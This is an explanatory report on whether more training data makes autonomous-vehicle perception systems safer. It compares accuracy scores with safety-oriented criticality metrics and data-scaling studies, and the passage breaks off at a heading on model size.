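# Does adding training images make a perception system safer, and which images do?

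## What accuracy measures and what safety requires

A perception system is the part of a machine that estimates what is around it from sensor data, usually from cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Another part, the controller, uses that estimate to choose an action, such as braking or steering. Robotaxis, cars with automatic braking, and many drones work this way. Most modern perception systems are neural networks that learn from images in which people have marked the objects. When a network makes too many mistakes, developers usually add more training images.

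More images usually raise the network's average accuracy, but they don't necessarily make the machine safer, because accidents depend on a small share of the mistakes and the average covers all of them. Lydia Gauerhof, a research engineer at Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021) that the quantity and variety of data do not by themselves guarantee safe behaviour, and that what counts as a failure may depend on the components that process the detector's output.

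### From one image to the brakes

A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane 60 metres ahead. Its camera takes, say, 20 images a second. For each image the detector, the network that finds objects, returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian"), a position and a confidence between 0 and 1. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, and many vehicles merge the result with lidar or radar data. The controller compares the distance to each object with the car's stopping distance and brakes if the object is too close.

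Time to collision is the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present motion. Here the car is 60 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), so the time to collision is 4.3 seconds. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a study that uses the controller's needs to choose which parts of an image the detector processes, counts a frontal collision as preventable only if the need to brake arises at least v/(6 m/s²) + 0.4 s before contact, where v is the car's speed. At 50 km/h that is 2.7 seconds, or 38 metres. The rule is cautious, because a car that starts braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.4 seconds stops within 22 metres. The car can therefore still stop in time if the detector misses the pedestrian in one image, or in thirty, but not if the misses go on for three seconds, which leaves 18 metres.

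In simulations, the length of a gap in detection matters more than the number of misses. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate, as long as each gap was short. The tolerable gap can be very short, though. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that 27.3% of simulated highway runs ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds. The vehicle reappeared before the impact, but the controller treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late. A controller that kept a record of the vehicle might well have tolerated the same gap.

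Other errors do not change what the car does, sometimes because a later component corrects them. Gauerhof notes that a tracker may reject an implausible detection and that a second sensor may correct a position. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, so the car still stops. An error can even push the controller towards the right action. In an example from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), the perception system overestimates the chance that a traffic cone blocks the way, which only strengthens the controller's preference for stopping, already the best choice.

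Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, turn this into a definition. A perception error is safety-relevant if and only if it changes the controller's safety decision, either by causing a needless emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. For a car that follows another, the dangerous case is

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance.

In this test, a missed object counts as infinitely far away. A phantom object in the next lane may not matter at all, while an error of a few metres in the distance to the car ahead may. Even then, the error causes a crash only if it comes at the wrong moment. Failing to detect the car ahead does no harm if that car is pulling away.

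### What the usual scores count

To score a detector, engineers run it on labelled images that it did not train on and match its boxes with the real objects, by overlap or by distance. A box that matches a real object is a true positive. A box with no object behind it is a false positive, and an object with no box is a false negative, or miss. Two ratios follow:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
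- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold that engineers set for accepting a box. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision avoids the need to choose a threshold by averaging precision over the whole range of recall, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The mean of that number over all object classes (mAP) is a standard headline score for detectors.

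Recall counts every object equally, wherever it is. *EPSM* (2025) simulates an intersection where the detector misses only one vehicle, which is approaching from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 as the two vehicles approach each other. Conversely, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) compared older detectors on a motorway scene and found that the one with the fewest detections had found the most collision-relevant objects.

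Standard accuracy measures also don't account for whether a position error is dangerous. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows two boxes for a truck ahead, one too near and one too far by the same amount. The measures rate them equally, but only the box that is too far away could make the controller brake late.

Training has the same flaw. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard training weights every example equally, whereas safety engineers calculate risk by multiplying how often a situation occurs (exposure) by how bad the outcome is (severity). A rare situation with a terrible outcome can matter as much as a common one with a mild outcome, but it contributes far less to the average.

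A recall figure reveals little about how often a detector's misses would cause severe crashes, as a rough calculation by Oboril and colleagues illustrates. They ran a lidar detector with a recall of about 90% on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three misses that could have led to severe or fatal injury. They then multiplied the rate of severe misses by the share of time in which a miss would cause a collision, about 20% on their motorway data. The result was one severe collision every 0.4 hours, compared with one every 130,000 hours for human drivers on German motorways. This is not a forecast for a real vehicle, because the detector was an academic one working alone, and the calculation treats every missed frame as a new event and assumes that the vehicle ahead stands still. It also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous moments than in safe ones, which is doubtful if darkness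 or spray causes both the misses and the danger.

### Scoring recordings and scoring behaviour

All the scores so far come from open-loop evaluation, in which the system produces outputs for recorded data and those outputs don't affect what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the system acts in a simulator or on a test track, and the scene responds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists what recordings cannot show, including compounding errors and the system's ability to recover from them.

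Open-loop accuracy is somewhat useful as a guide to safety. Liao and colleagues compared detector scores with collision rates in closed-loop simulation and found a correlation of 0.70 for mAP and 0.81 for a broader standard score, the nuScenes Detection Score. A version that also checks whether each box covers the near side of the object had a correlation of 0.93. But a correlation across different detectors is weak evidence about the effect of a small change to one of them, such as adding a batch of training images. When the same group kept the training images the same but changed one driving model's training objective to favour the near side of objects, the share of its planned paths that hit something fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its detection score fell from 52.43 to 51.46. These collisions were counted open-loop, against recorded traffic, so the result shows that accuracy and a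 proxy for safety can move in opposite directions, but it does not show whether the change makes real driving safer.

A closed-loop driving score also combines collisions with other measures, so anyone interested in safety has to count the collisions separately. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for driving models on recordings and in a simulator. How closely a model's planned path followed the recorded one did not significantly predict its simulator score (rank correlation −0.36, seven models). An open-loop score built from collision, lane and progress checks predicted it much better (0.90, eight models). Yet the model with the best collision record in the open-loop test came only fifth of eight in the simulator, because slow driving also lowers the simulator score. The test software can also interfere with how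 a model drives. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the default controller in the same simulator benchmark can replace a model's own steering.

### The two values of a batch of images

Let D be the training set and z a batch of images that might join it. Write A for an average performance score such as recall or mAP, and R for the expected harm from the whole system, controller included, over the driving it will do. Then

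accuracy value of z = A(D + z) − A(D)

safety value of z = R(D) − R(D + z)

The order changes so that a positive number means an improvement in both lines, since a good batch raises A and lowers R. A batch can have a large accuracy value and a zero or negative safety value.

Both numbers depend on what D already holds as well as on the added images. The first thousand night scenes will probably teach a network more than the tenth thousand. The controller affects R directly, because a car that slows down at every crossing can tolerate later detections, and it affects A when A scores the planned path instead of the boxes. Both numbers also depend on where the system is used. Night images might help a car on unlit country roads a lot, but they do next to nothing for a shuttle that runs only by day. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration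 (NHTSA), proposed a two-year delay to its automatic braking standard. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light.

An invented example shows how much the two values can differ. A test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 are in the vehicle's path at a distance where missing them would prevent the vehicle from braking in time. The other 9,800 are on pavements, behind the vehicle or far away. A team trains a detector, then retrains it with either batch A or batch B.

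| Training set | Misses among the 9,800 others | Misses among the 200 in the path | Recall, all pedestrians | Recall, the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 980 | 20 | 90.00% | 90% |
| D + batch A | 490 | 22 | 94.88% | 89% |
| D + batch B | 980 | 10 | 90.10% | 95% |

With recall as the score, batch A has an accuracy value of 4.88 percentage points and batch B has one of 0.10, so a team that chooses by recall would take batch A. Suppose that each miss in the path carries the same expected harm h, that the other misses carry none, and that false positives don't change. Batch A raises critical misses by 10%, so its safety value is −2h. Batch B halves them, so its safety value is +10h.

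This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the other 9,800 do not matter. Batch A removes 490 misses among them. If each of those misses carried even 1/245 of the harm of a miss in the path, batch A would break even, and at about 1/41 it would match batch B. Missing a pedestrian behind the car surely does less harm than either fraction, but missing one who is about to step off the kerb surely does more. The 200 must therefore be identified correctly, which is the purpose of criticality scores. The two extra misses under batch A could also be due to chance, in the test set or in the training run, and a significance test is needed to check this.

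### Harm from needless braking

The example held false positives fixed because a team could otherwise halve the critical misses without any new images, by lowering the detector's confidence threshold. Recall would rise, but the detector would also mistake more shadows for pedestrians, causing the car to brake unnecessarily.

Needless braking mainly endangers the people behind. The danger depends on how hard and how long the car brakes, and on how close the next vehicle is. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h, a false alarm that causes one second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the following car is less than 20 metres away. But mild braking can add up. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a phantom object that lasts for 24 frames. Avoiding it would take only 1.46 m/s² of braking in each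 frame, but would slow the car by 17.5 m/s in total.

The field record on false braking is mixed. In July 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Drivers had complained of losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing ahead (*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, 2026), but the agency saw no significant risk of rear-end collisions (Mint, *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles*, 2026). The complaints about trucks are more serious. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* describes a still-open investigation of Freightliner trucks, with 18 complaints of false emergency braking, some of which brought the truck to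 a complete stop in its lane.

R therefore has to include both kinds of error, weighted by the harm each does. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires cars to avoid contact with test vehicles and test pedestrians, and includes two tests in which the car must not brake hard for a harmless object. *Check Your Blind Spots* likewise counts failures to brake when required separately from unnecessary hard braking.

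## Finding the perception errors that endanger people

The comparison of batches A and B started from a list of the 200 pedestrians who mattered. A real test set has no such list, so engineers need a rule that picks out the dangerous misses among thousands of harmless ones. Most rules give each object a criticality, a number for how much an error on that object matters for safety. The simplest rules compute it from positions and speeds. Other rules run a controller on both the detector's output and the true scene, then compare the two resulting plans.

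### Criticality from position and motion

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, take an object's velocity relative to the car, treat the car as standing still, and extend the object's path in a straight line. This gives three quantities:

- d, the present distance to the object
- r, the distance at the point of closest approach
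- t, the time until closest approach

Engineers set a limit for each: D, R and T. Each quantity then becomes a score that falls from 1 to 0 along a parabola and stays at 0 beyond the limit. For distance,

κd = max(0, 1 − d²/D²)

and κr and κt have the same form. The object's criticality combines them:

κ = 1 − (1 − κd)(1 − κr)(1 − κt)

If the object is moving away, or has exactly the same velocity as the car, κr and κt are 0. If its velocity is unknown, both are 1.

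The table shows the results of these formulas for four invented objects around a car travelling at 50 km/h. The limits, D = 30 m, R = 20 m and T = 8 s, come from one of Ceccarelli and Montecchi's illustrations.

| Object | d | r | t | κd | κr | κt | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian standing in the lane ahead | 60 m | 0 m | 4.3 s | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Parked car, 40 m ahead and 3 m to the side | 40 m | 3 m | 2.9 s | 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
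| Pedestrian standing behind the car | 10 m | – | – | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Car ahead at the same speed | 35 m | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pedestrian in the lane rightly gets the maximum, but she would get it at any distance, because r = 0 is enough on its own. The formula therefore scores missing her at 60 metres, where the vehicle has time to spare, the same as missing her at 25 metres, where it has almost none. It also gives nearly full weight to a parked car that the vehicle will pass safely.

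The weights then replace the counts in recall and precision. Let κ be an object's criticality computed from its true position and velocity, and κ′ its criticality computed from the detector's estimates of both.

- safety-weighted recall = sum of κ′ over the real objects that the detector found / sum of κ over all real objects
- reliability-weighted precision = sum of κ over the real objects that the detector found / sum of κ′ over all detections

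The precision and recall can each be at most 1. Missing a critical object lowers the recall, and detecting a nonexistent object close in front of the car lowers the precision. Critical Average Precision summarises the two over all confidence thresholds, as ordinary average precision does.

Because safety-weighted recall uses κ′ in the numerator, it can be perfect even when the detector misses a car. If two cars each have a true criticality of 0.5, and the detector misses one and overrates the other at 1, the recall is 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. The mistake does lower the precision to 0.5, but that looks like a false-alarm problem. Recall used alone should therefore have κ in the numerator.

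Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. They counted only cars and tried 1,500 combinations of D, R and T. When a detected box had to lie within 0.5 metres of the real car, the rankings by Critical Average Precision and ordinary Average Precision differed in 567 combinations. When the limit was 4 metres, they differed in 1,425. In some of these combinations, the detector with the best ordinary score ranked below several others by Critical Average Precision.

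These changes show that the choice of score matters, but they don't show which ranking is safer. Seven of the nine detectors share the same basic lidar design, so some of the swaps may reflect small differences between detectors. With 1,500 combinations to choose from, a team could also find one that makes its favourite detector look good. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say the limits should come from the application's requirements, which in practice means setting them before anyone looks at the scores.

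Weights like these may well leave the choice between batches A and B unchanged. Batch B scores higher only if the average weight of the 490 misses that batch A removes is less than 1/41 of the weight of a miss in the path. With D = 30 m, a pedestrian standing behind the car gets more weight than that at any distance up to 29.6 metres. On a test set with many people on nearby pavements, safety-weighted recall would probably still be higher with batch A.

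### Criticality from the controller's plan

A pedestrian behind the car gets a high score in the table because the formula includes no information about what the car will do next. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) get that information from a planner, a network they trained on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will drive. The planner takes a map and the objects detected over the past two seconds. It outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30 cm square around its current position, at a series of moments over the next four seconds or so.

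They run the planner once with the true objects, which gives a probability p for each square, and once with the detector's objects, which gives q. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

PKL = sum over future moments and squares of p × log(p/q)

The score is 0 if the two plans are identical and grows as they diverge. To measure how much an object matters, Philion and colleagues deleted it from the true scene and recomputed the score. The objects that mattered most were not always the nearest. When they inserted phantom objects, the most harmful positions were mainly along the car's likely path.

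They also deleted five vehicles per scene, choosing them by distance in one test and by speed in another. PKL rose more when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score hardly changed. They then picked 75 scenes where the two scores ranked two sets of errors in opposite order, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. Of 730 answers, 79% matched PKL's ranking. This is evidence only that PKL matches ordinary intuition about danger. Some workers' comments, such as reports that the car had hit something, also suggest that they misunderstood the task.

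PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change does. Suppose a planner has only two options at a single moment, stopping and driving on. With a pedestrian ahead, the true plan might give stopping a probability of 95%, while the plan based on a detector that misses her gives it only 10%. PKL is then 0.95 × log(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.90), or 1.99. If the road is empty but the detector reports an object that isn't there, the true plan might give driving on 95% and the detector's plan 10%. PKL is again 1.99, although the first error causes the car to hit the pedestrian and the second causes an unnecessary stop.

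*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* makes the same objection using the example of a traffic cone that the car perceives in the wrong place. In one case the error sends the car on a long but harmless detour. In another it causes a small swerve into the real cone, which changes the plan less but does far more damage. The paper's alternative applies to controllers that give each possible outcome a utility and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Only the part of a perception error that changes the difference in expected utility between two actions can affect that choice. The paper calls the rest planning-invariant.

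Its worked example is a car 2 metres wide on a road 6 metres wide, with a cone near the left edge, 2 to 3 metres from the centre. Hitting the cone carries a penalty of 10, and braking hard carries a penalty of 5. With the cone in its true position, driving on has no penalty, so it is better than braking by 5. If the perception system places the cone 2 metres too far to the right, in front of the car, driving on appears to carry a penalty of 10, so braking appears better by 5. If it places the cone 5 metres too far to the right, at the opposite edge of the road, driving on still appears better by 5, so the larger error is harmless.

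This approach comes closest to Oboril and colleagues' definition of a safety-relevant error because it uses the vehicle's own controller and the penalties that controller assigns. But if the controller penalizes collisions too lightly, dangerous errors will look minor. Many newer driving networks also have no explicit utilities to read out.

PKL often agrees with the ordinary score, mAP. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared three detectors on nuScenes, and both metrics ranked them in the same order. The two diverged in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain, at night and when the car was stationary. One detector's mAP was similar at standstill (0.49) and in the lowest range of moving speeds (0.51), but its PKL was 0.13 at standstill and 1.35 in that range (lower is better). This makes sense because a car waiting at a red light can miss many objects without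 any effect on its plan.

*Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) describes a case where a worse PKL may not mean less safe driving. Ceccarelli and Montecchi kept every box with a very high criticality, even if its confidence fell below the detector's threshold, and fed the result to PKL's planner on ten nuScenes sequences. The median PKL worsened from 22.7 to 27.3 because the rule also let in many phantom objects. Yet in one scene, with a somewhat lower criticality limit, the same rule restored a bus that the detector had found and then discarded, and the plan moved closer to the correct one. One scene can't show that the rule is safer overall, but it shows why an average PKL isn't enough to judge the rule's safety. Ceccarelli and Montecchi also say that PKL doesn't indicate whether a path is safe.

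The opposite filter, which removes boxes of low criticality, improved the same detector's median PKL from 22.7 to 9.0. This result also calls for some caution. The limit was chosen by experiment as the best one found, and since a limit of zero would have left the score unchanged, the search could hardly have made it worse.

### Weighting single pixels

Some perception systems assign a class, such as road or person, to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. This is called segmentation, and it is usually scored by intersection over union (IoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels correctly given that class, divided by that number plus the pixels wrongly given the class and the pixels of that class the system missed. The mean over classes is called mIoU. A distant child may cover a few hundred pixels out of two million, so missing the child barely lowers mIoU.

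Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, multiply each wrong pixel by a weight:

weighted IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + sum of the weights of the wrong pixels)

A pixel's weight depends on five criteria. It rises in crowded areas, close to the camera, where the network is unsure, where a class appears in an unusual part of the image, and where confusing two classes is more dangerous. The danger ratings draw on a scale of injury severity, so labelling a person as road gets the highest rating. A weight of 1 leaves a pixel's influence unchanged.

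They used the score to test a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images, on ordinary validation images and a small selection of corner cases, unusual situations that a perception system may handle badly. The weighting made almost no difference on the validation images (80.23% without it, 80.35% with it) but lowered the score on the corner cases from 74.12% to 72.33%, with large differences between types of corner case.

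| Type of corner case | mIoU | Weighted mIoU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, such as a change of weather | 54.06% | 48.98% | −5.08 |
| Collective, such as an unusual crowd | 78.01% | 75.71% | −2.30 |
| Contextual, such as a person standing in an open car | 76.21% | 74.92% | −1.29 |
| Hardware, such as motion blur | 79.48% | 78.98% | −0.50 |
| Object, such as an unfamiliar thing on the road | 80.12% | 80.46% | +0.34 |
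| Physical, such as overexposure | 78.34% | 79.14% | +0.80 |

A fall means that the network's errors lie mostly where the weights are high. By this measure, crowds and changed surroundings are the worst corner cases, while overexposure hardly matters. But each row is based on three images, so the order could easily change with another three.

Two of the criteria are also questionable. The first gives more weight where the network is unsure, so a network that confidently labels a pedestrian as road gets a smaller penalty than one that makes the same error with low confidence, although the confident error is surely worse for a controller that relies on confidence. The second, which Breitenstein and colleagues call time to collision, assumes a speed of 50 km/h everywhere, so it measures distance. It gives an approaching car and a parked one the same weight if they are equally far away.

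### Where the scores fail

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car detects her immediately and brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.4 seconds, as in the stopping rule from *Check Your Blind Spots*, it hits her at 32 km/h. If it detects her 0.4 seconds later, it hits her at 44 km/h. The images from those 0.4 seconds matter more than all the later ones, but neither score singles them out. The object criticality model covers only objects in the sensors' line of sight, so it leaves her out while the van hides her, and once she is visible it gives every image about the same weight. PKL can't account for her before she appears, because she is missing from both versions of the scene it compares. At 30 km/h the car would have stopped in time in both cases, so part of the problem is that the controller drove past the van too fast.

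These metrics also account poorly for how long a miss lasts. Safety-weighted recall sums over images, so ten scattered misses lower it as much as ten equally critical misses in a row, even though only the misses in a row are likely to cause a crash. PKL does somewhat better, since its planner receives five snapshots from the past two seconds and can probably compensate for one missing snapshot. But nuScenes has labels only every half second, so a gap of 0.45 seconds, long enough to cause collisions in the simulated lidar attacks, can fall entirely between two labels. A test for such gaps needs labels on every image, or a tracker that fills in the missing labels.

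The geometric score also can't discount errors that don't change the controller's output, because it doesn't include a controller. PKL can, but it uses a substitute for the vehicle's own planner, and different errors may affect the two. To find which errors endanger people near its own vehicles, a team has to run the comparison with its own controller and repeat it after every major change to that controller.

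Researchers disagree about whether to penalize perception errors that almost change a car's action. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* describes a car that drives between two phantom cones without changing course. A score based on the final path gives no penalty, but the paper argues for one because the cones have already changed how the controller weighs its options. The final path is arguably the right measure for counting the hazards in one recording. How close the cones came to changing the car's course also matters when predicting what will happen on other roads, since a third phantom cone or a slightly narrower lane might make the car change course.

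All the scores also make assumptions about how other people will move. The clearest failure is in the last row of the first table, where the car ahead has a criticality of 0 because the score assumes it will keep the same speed. If it brakes hard, the following car is 35 metres behind and needs to have detected it already. PKL assumes that nobody reacts to anybody else during the few seconds it covers. Its planner has no destination, so at an intersection it can't predict whether the car will turn left or right. This reduces the penalty for missing a pedestrian on the left-hand crossing, even when the car is about to turn left.

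Abrecht and colleagues note that electric scooters are absent from many training sets, so detectors generally classify their riders as pedestrians. A controller that predicts the rider's position from walking pace will then be wrong about where the rider will be in two seconds. PKL in its original form also misses this mistake, because its planner receives only the map and five snapshots, which contain the outlines of the boxes without their classes.

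Some of these faults have obvious repairs, such as accounting for possible braking by the car ahead, but a repaired score would still have to be tested to see whether it predicts crashes any better. In 2024 Ceccarelli and Montecchi complained that work on criticality rarely demonstrates any gain in the safety of the whole system, and the original tests of the three scores here did not compare them with collisions. Liao and colleagues compared detector scores with simulated collisions, and these three scores need the same kind of test. The score that did best in that comparison concerns where the edge of a box lies, so its success can't be assumed to carry over to weights for whole objects.

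### Objects that the test sets lack

Even a perfect scoring method can find errors only on objects in the test set. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023), in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, asked whether six public driving datasets contain the objects that a car must detect to brake in time. They started from braking distances of 14 metres at 50 km/h, about 55 metres at 100 km/h and about 93 metres at 130 km/h, assuming a dry road, a deceleration of 7 m/s² and no reaction delay. Then they counted the labelled objects beyond the longest distance.

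| Dataset | Pedestrians beyond 93 m | Vehicles beyond 93 m |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft Level 5 | 55 | 1,574 |
| nuScenes | 6 | 2,464 |
| A2D2 (Audi) | 0 | 4 |
| ONCE | 0 | 0 |
| Waymo Open | 0 | 0 |
| KITTI | 0 | 0 |

The Waymo set has 12 million labelled 3D boxes, and none of those they analysed lay this far away. They suggest that low camera resolution and rules against labelling very small objects explain part of the gap. Waymo's lidar data also end at 75 metres. At motorway speed, a one-second reaction delay would add another 36 metres to the distance, which makes the shortage worse.

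The analysis by Diviš and colleagues is strictly one of distance, although they present it as one of time to collision. They used still images and assumed that every obstacle was stationary, so we can't tell from their counts how many objects were on a collision course. Ordinary recordings probably contain few such objects, because drivers try to avoid them. *EvTTC* (2024), a dataset made for estimating time to collision, treats emergency braking, in which speed falls rapidly and little time is left, as a feature that distinguishes driving datasets.

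Benchmark rules can exclude distant objects from scoring even when the dataset contains them. The nuScenes benchmark ignores everything more than 50 metres away, including all 2,464 of its distant vehicles. By the formula that Diviš and colleagues use, a car needs 50 metres to stop from about 95 km/h. A faster car would have to start braking for objects more than 50 metres away, and a nuScenes score, weighted or not, doesn't measure whether a detector finds them.

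Diviš and colleagues propose computing average precision separately for the objects beyond each braking distance and averaging the results. This would stop the many nearby objects from hiding failures on the distant ones, but it can't make up for missing data. If a detector finds all six of the distant pedestrians in nuScenes, its true miss rate for such pedestrians could still be as high as 39%, at a 95% confidence level and assuming the six are independent. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would have to find about 300 in a row.

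## Whether safety improves as the training set grows

A direct way to test whether more data makes a machine safer is to train the same system on larger and larger sets and count its simulated accidents each time. Few organisations have enough driving data for this. Three large studies with industry data have done something close to it, with conflicting results. The gains in closed-loop driving shrank or stopped as the data grew in two of the studies, but continued in the third.

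All three studies used models that plan a path, rather than detectors. Such a model learns by imitation, training on recordings of human driving to output the path the driver took. Its open-loop error is the distance between its planned path and the driver's on recordings it did not train on. Two of the studies used end-to-end models, in which a single network turns sensor data into a path, with no clear boundary between the perception system and the controller.

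### Three studies of growing training sets

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study with the carmaker Li Auto, trained one model design on sets of 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations. A demonstration is a short recording of human driving, here about 27 seconds on average. The model used seven cameras and a lidar. On 1,300 test recordings, its open-loop error Y fell with the number of demonstrations X as

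Y = 0.6833 · X^(−0.188)

This is a power law, so multiplying the data by a given factor always cuts the error by the same percentage. Doubling the data cuts the error by 12%, and using ten times the data cuts it by 35%. Halving the error takes 40 times the data.

For the closed-loop test, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes as 3D simulations in which the model could drive. They scored it on safety, comfort, obedience to traffic rules, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation rose steadily with more data, but safety rose quickly at first and then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They guess that once the planned path is close to the human driver's, further small corrections rarely affect safety.

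The slowdown doesn't prove that safety and error follow different laws. Zheng and colleagues plot the error on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, but they plot the safety score on an ordinary vertical axis, where a power law also flattens. Suppose a model fails in 20% of scenes and each tenfold increase in data cuts the failure rate by 35%. Three such increases lower the rate to 13.0%, 8.4% and then 5.5%, so the gains shrink from 7.0 points to 4.6 and 3.0 under the same power law.

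A hundred scenes are also too few to detect moderate gains. If one model crashed in ten scenes and a better one avoided five of those crashes without adding any, the difference would still not be statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.06). Zheng and colleagues add that their open-loop and closed-loop tests are not fully aligned, so some of the difference between the two curves may come from the tests.

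The plateau is clearer in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The training sets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice the size of the last. The main model plans the next three seconds of driving from a front-camera image. The researchers tested it in the simulator on two motorway scenarios with little traffic and measured the average distance it drove before leaving the drivable area. That distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about 1 km, while open-loop error kept falling through the next five doublings.

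Zheng and colleagues' guess can't explain this plateau, since a car that leaves the road every kilometre has plenty of room to improve. But the test measures lane keeping, so it provides little evidence about whether more data would prevent collisions, let alone missed pedestrians.

The favourable result comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 55 times Naumann and colleagues' largest set. They trained 84 models of different sizes to predict how road users move, then adapted the best-sized ones to drive a given route. Each simulated scene lasts 30 seconds. Some of the other road users replay their recorded motion, and others react to the car. A scene counts as a failure if any of these happens:

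- the car causes a collision
- it gets much further along the route than the human driver did
- it gets much less far than the human driver did

The number of failures fell as training computation grew, roughly following a power law plus a constant. Waymo concludes in a post on its website, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, that more data and computation can improve real-world driving.

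A drop in the combined failure count does not establish that collisions fell. Suppose a small model fails in 100 scenes: 45 with too much progress, 45 with too little and 10 with a collision. If a larger model fails in 25, 25 and 10, its total drops by 40% with no change in safety. Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted every model to have a similar balance between too much and too little progress, so a model couldn't do well just by driving too aggressively or too cautiously. But they plot only the combined count. They also plot it against computation, which increases with both model size and the amount of data, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of data.

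Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. Waymo is less careful on its website, where it tells developers they can begin to know "with certainty" that more and better data will help. That conclusion also suits Waymo commercially, because it has far more driving data than either of the other teams.

### Possible reasons for the difference

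Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models with different designs. That is a fair criticism of many comparisons, including the one by Wang and colleagues in the first section, but it doesn't apply to the work of Zheng and Naumann and their colleagues, who also kept one basic design while they added data.

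The models' inputs are a more promising explanation. Waymo's model receives the positions, speeds and sizes of road users, along with lane lines and traffic lights, instead of images, so another system has already done the perception. The other two models must learn both perception and driving from the same recordings. Simulated images can also differ from real ones in ways that cause a network to make mistakes. Naumann and colleagues altered their training images to reduce that difference, but the plateau remained.

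But clean inputs alone don't prevent a plateau. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, fixed at 1.4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on tracked objects from a public Waymo dataset. They also trained a model of 1.2 million parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator and learns from the results of its actions. The table shows how often each model hit another vehicle in scenes it had not trained on, averaged over three training runs.

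| Training scenes | Collisions, imitation | Collisions, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| 500 | 11.1% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| 5,000 | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | – |
| 40,000 | 7.1% | – |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | – |

Of the four studies, this one gives the best evidence on collisions, because it reports them separately and varies the amount of data while keeping the model the same size. More data made the imitation model much safer at first, but increasing the data 16-fold, from 5,000 scenes to 80,000, made no further difference. The dip at 20,000 may be due to chance, since the runs at 40,000 varied by several points.

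After training on 80,000 scenes, the imitation model collided in 7.6% of those scenes and 7.3% of new ones. Unfamiliar scenes were therefore not its main problem, and more scenes of the same kind would probably not have helped. The model's size or the way it learned may have been the limit instead.

#### Model size

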